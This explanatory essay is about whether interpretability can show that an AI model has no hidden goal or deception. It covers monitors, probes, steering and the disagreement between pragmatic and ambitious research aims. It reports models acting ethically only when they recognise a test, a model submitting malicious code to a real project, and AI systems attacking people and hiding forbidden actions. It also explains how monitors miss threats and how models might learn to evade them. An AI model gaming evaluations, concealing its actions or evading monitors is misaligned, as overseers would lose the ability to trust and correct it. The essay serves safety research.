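A full description of a large model may be impossible to get, or too complicated to read. How much that matters depends on what someone wants to claim. If changing a component changes the model's answer on some input, that component can influence the behaviour, whatever the rest of the network does. This is a claim that something is present, and a few good experiments on one part of the model can support it. A claim that something is absent, such as that nothing in the model pursues a hidden goal, covers every component and every input the model might receive, so a single exception makes it false.

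Testing a model's outputs gives weak support for absence. If a model misbehaves on a proportion $r$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, 10,000 tests will miss it 99% of the time. The chance of missing it can be higher still if the tests don't resemble the inputs the model will meet in use, or if the model behaves differently under test.

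In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that researchers could ever rigorously prove that a model contains no circuits for deception. He asks how they would know they hadn't missed one, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%. Even 99.9% might not be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model and found that it used 9,972 pieces, six of which were active almost only on emoticons. Someone who had described 99.9% of the pieces would have about ten left, and all six could be among them.

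A claim that a network contains a particular circuit can also be wrong, because a different circuit may explain the same result. But researchers can usually check for this mistake by running more experiments on the same behaviour, without explaining the rest of the network.

### What common uses require

| Use | Claim it depends on | What partial understanding can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an incident | Certain factors led to this action | Experiments that change one factor at a time |
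| Steering | Changing this signal changes the behaviour and does little other harm | Tests of the behaviour and of ordinary abilities |
| Monitoring, when the alarm sounds | A warning sign is present | A reason to investigate |
| Monitoring, when it stays silent | No such problem is present | Some reassurance, if the monitor rarely misses |
| Certifying that there is no hidden goal | Nothing in the model pursues one on any input | A record of failed searches |

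Explaining a past incident doesn't require an account of everything else the model might do. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks. That result, which required only a changed prompt, counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. It is harder to determine what a model was "thinking" when it acted without looking inside it, and Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on such questions.

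In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, perhaps deliberately or perhaps out of confusion. What people should do next depends on which it was, and he expects no proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a vector from its activations while it runs. The effect on the target behaviour is easy to measure. It is harder to be sure that nothing else has changed, but for many purposes it is enough to check the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

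Monitoring depends on both kinds of claim. Suppose that 100 of a million runs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which only 90 are real, so each alarm needs further checking. The other 10 harmful runs will be among the roughly 990,000 it doesn't flag. An unflagged run therefore has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all runs, which is useful but not a guarantee. The 90% figure also has to be measured on known cases, and a new model may misbehave in ways those cases don't include.

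A monitor can be very simple. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Shone and Dunlap tried using single neurons as detectors, which requires no training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neither method requires knowing how the model produces the signal. Their error rates matter more, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

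Some of the larger hopes for interpretability depend on showing that something is absent from a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks" instead of discovering them one by one. Finding the mechanism behind one jailbreak would help to block it and perhaps similar ones, but blocking all jailbreaks requires knowing that there is no other way to jailbreak the model.

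### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, shows how much a narrow intervention can achieve. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

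Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove that recognition. In Nanda's description, they took the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the two gave them a direction to subtract during the evaluation:

$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}} \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$ are the activations on the two prompts, $h$ is an activation during the evaluation, and α sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better at this than the vector from a single pair of prompts.

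The method required access to the activations, a suspicion about what was wrong with the tests, and a way to tell whether the model misbehaved. It also required a capable model, since earlier models had been much worse at recognising tests. Nobody needed to know which components detect a test, how the model gets from "this is a test" to a safer choice, or what most of the network does.

Those questions stayed open, and the true rate of misbehaviour is still unknown. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some of the tests, in which case 8% is too low. The figure could also be too high, if the subtraction disturbed something besides test recognition. Nanda, Engels and colleagues regard telling these two possibilities apart as a core difficulty of such work. The tests also covered only the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic had thought to include.

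The result is still strong evidence against the reassuring reading of the 0% score, because a single change to the model's activations brought misbehaviour back. A rate that stayed at 0% would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been well behaved or the vector might have missed the signal that mattered. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

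The Sonnet team already suspected test recognition when they built their vector. A newer method can suggest hypotheses that researchers have not yet considered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other predicts the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

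Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so. The method's training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. They also tested the method on a model that had been deliberately made misaligned. AI agents that could read the descriptions investigated it better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Finding a planted problem again shows only that something is present, because a description that mentions no hidden goal may have left it out.

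### The case for partial aims

By December 2025, when Nanda described the Sonnet 4.5 case, his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in today's models. For example, to learn how to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, researchers can try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and develop new ones only if those fail.

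The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to improve how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. The scores improved, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues could not say what a lower error meant in practice, or how low it had to be. They learned far more from trying to use the features in practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The features were useful for finding things that nobody had been looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

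Timing was another reason. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they think AGI within two to five years is likely enough to favour research that would help by then. Capable models also now show behaviours worth studying directly, including reward hacking and pretending to be aligned. Meanwhile, the technical obstacles to decompilation remained. The team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

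A proxy task can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly.

A year later, in December 2026, Lindsey reported a similar change in Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly worked on breaking models down into readable components and explaining how these work together. It now puts more effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It works on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how models think and how training generalises, often at a higher level than individual mechanisms.

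Anthropic's reasons came partly from incidents in which its own model, Claude, and other AI systems had attacked real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone had to work out why and explain it to the public. The team also worried that it would catch fewer problems by reading a model's written reasoning as models did more of their thinking internally.

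Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic now uses such translation tools as the basis for monitors on its production models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement supports using the monitors to catch some problems, but not treating the absence of an alert as proof that there are none.

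### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, answered DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may build up a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

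Gao's second argument is that a developer who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models. Someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it works cannot tell when it will break again. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. This worry applies to the Sonnet 4.5 vector, because its success does not show whether a similar vector would work on a model that represents tests differently.

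One reader of Gao's post adds that partial methods may stop working if developers train against them. Training a model until an internal alarm stops sounding may teach it to hide whatever set off the alarm. Using the alarm only to choose between finished models is safer, but still creates some pressure toward hiding. The reader hopes that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of the problem. The reader also hopes it would be harder for a model to evade, but this is untested.

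Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, which should do no harm if the explanation is right. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He admits this gives them little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than the last. As a next step, he proposes an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Patterns found there might make the next model easier to explain, even if the method could never be used on a frontier model.

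Parameter decomposition is meant to explain the network's own computation, since a replacement model can reach the same outputs by a different route. This difference matters most when researchers want to show that something is absent. When a feature in a replacement model seems to cause some behaviour, they can test it in the original. But if they find no sign of a hidden goal in the replacement, they have nothing to test, and the goal may be in the part of the original that the replacement failed to copy. Parameter decomposition at least accounts for all of the original weights, but researchers still have to understand the resulting pieces.

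Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that ambitious work should be judged like any other, by its results on tasks rather than its approximation error. The task can itself be a test of understanding. In one exercise they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it. A surprising prediction would also qualify, and the explanation of bracket counting in weight-sparse transformers has already produced one.

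This demand is fair when the aim is to find or change something, but it works less well when the aim is to show that something is absent. Researchers who plant a goal in a model know what they planted, but not what else the model contains. They can therefore measure how many planted goals a method finds, but not whether it missed anything else. Gao's tests of completeness address that gap more directly, although no current method passes the strict ones.

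The two sides also disagree less than their labels suggest. A commenter on Gao's post, trying to define full understanding, argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, since a perfect answer requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would make it wrong. If the aim is only a more robust answer than other methods give, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wants most of the ambitious research to continue, because it may produce new tools and seems more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and argues that the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

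### Critics of both aims

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, goes further. Its rule of thumb is that whatever someone hopes to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when the aim is to counter deception. In the AISI replay, changing the prompt was enough. Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case for the critique, because the obvious alternative was to write tests so realistic that the model would not recognise them, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect this to become very difficult.

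In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the mechanistic approach as a whole, arguing that large models are probably too complex to reduce to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity from the top down. Their argument applies to explaining single behaviours circuit by circuit as well as to decompiling whole models. It applies much less to steering, and the vector used on Sonnet 4.5 is close to the kind of tool they recommend.

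In May 2025, Nanda expressed his own doubts about how reliable interpretability is. He had once believed the common argument that only interpretability could expose a deceptive AI, because the AI could fake its words and actions much more easily than its internal processes. He came to think that this argument overestimates interpretability and underestimates tests of behaviour. Those tests have deep flaws, but Nanda thinks interpretability has equally deep ones, such as superposition and the errors in current tools, even if models make no attempt to hide their thoughts.

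He doesn't expect either approach to provide safeguards against superintelligence that are highly reliable, which he defines as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't think anything else can either. He makes an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he feels unable to predict.

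Nanda instead recommends combining imperfect safeguards. Developers can read a model's reasoning, edit it so that the model thinks it has already ruled out being in a test, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability adds a source of evidence whose mistakes may be different. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only

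$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one case in a thousand, which matches Nanda's 99.9%. If they all miss the same cases, the combination still misses 10%. Real safeguards will be somewhere in between, and a model that recognises tests could defeat several of them together. The benefit of adding interpretability therefore depends less on how often it works than on whether it works when the others fail, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

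In 2025, Nanda thought monitoring a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. The case for this has weakened as written reasoning has become less revealing.

### Would a full decompilation prove absence?

A readable program that matched a model exactly on every input could reveal behavior that tests would almost certainly miss. For example, a model might misbehave only after a secret phrase too long for anyone to find by chance. Someone reading the program could find the code that checks for the phrase, even without working out what the phrase was.

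A hidden goal may not be confined to one suspicious line of an explanation. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post worries that a nearly complete explanation would include a very long list of rules of thumb, and that nobody could say what might emerge from combining many individually sensible rules. The reader would also need to define what to look for. A model that can write a novel about a swindler must contain mechanisms for representing lies and plans to deceive. Finding them would not show that the model uses them against its developers, so a search for anything related to deception would flag every capable model.

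Even with a precise definition of the behaviour, someone would have to prove that no input triggers it. Readable code can make such a proof much shorter, as it does for carefully written software. But no procedure can always decide whether a line in an arbitrary program will ever run, and an AI agent that can keep writing notes, running code and reading the results is close to a general program. Its goals could also come from those notes or from a web page, so a proof about the weights alone would have to cover any text the agent might read.

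An incomplete decompilation might also spare developers from proving that the part they don't understand is harmless. One participant in the same discussion suggests that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deceptive circuit would have to be. But another estimates that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third notes that running a model on sparse autoencoder features still uses the features' exact strengths, which could carry information that the written descriptions leave out. To be sure they had excluded any deceptive circuit, developers would have to run the model from the descriptions themselves and accept any loss of ability that resulted.
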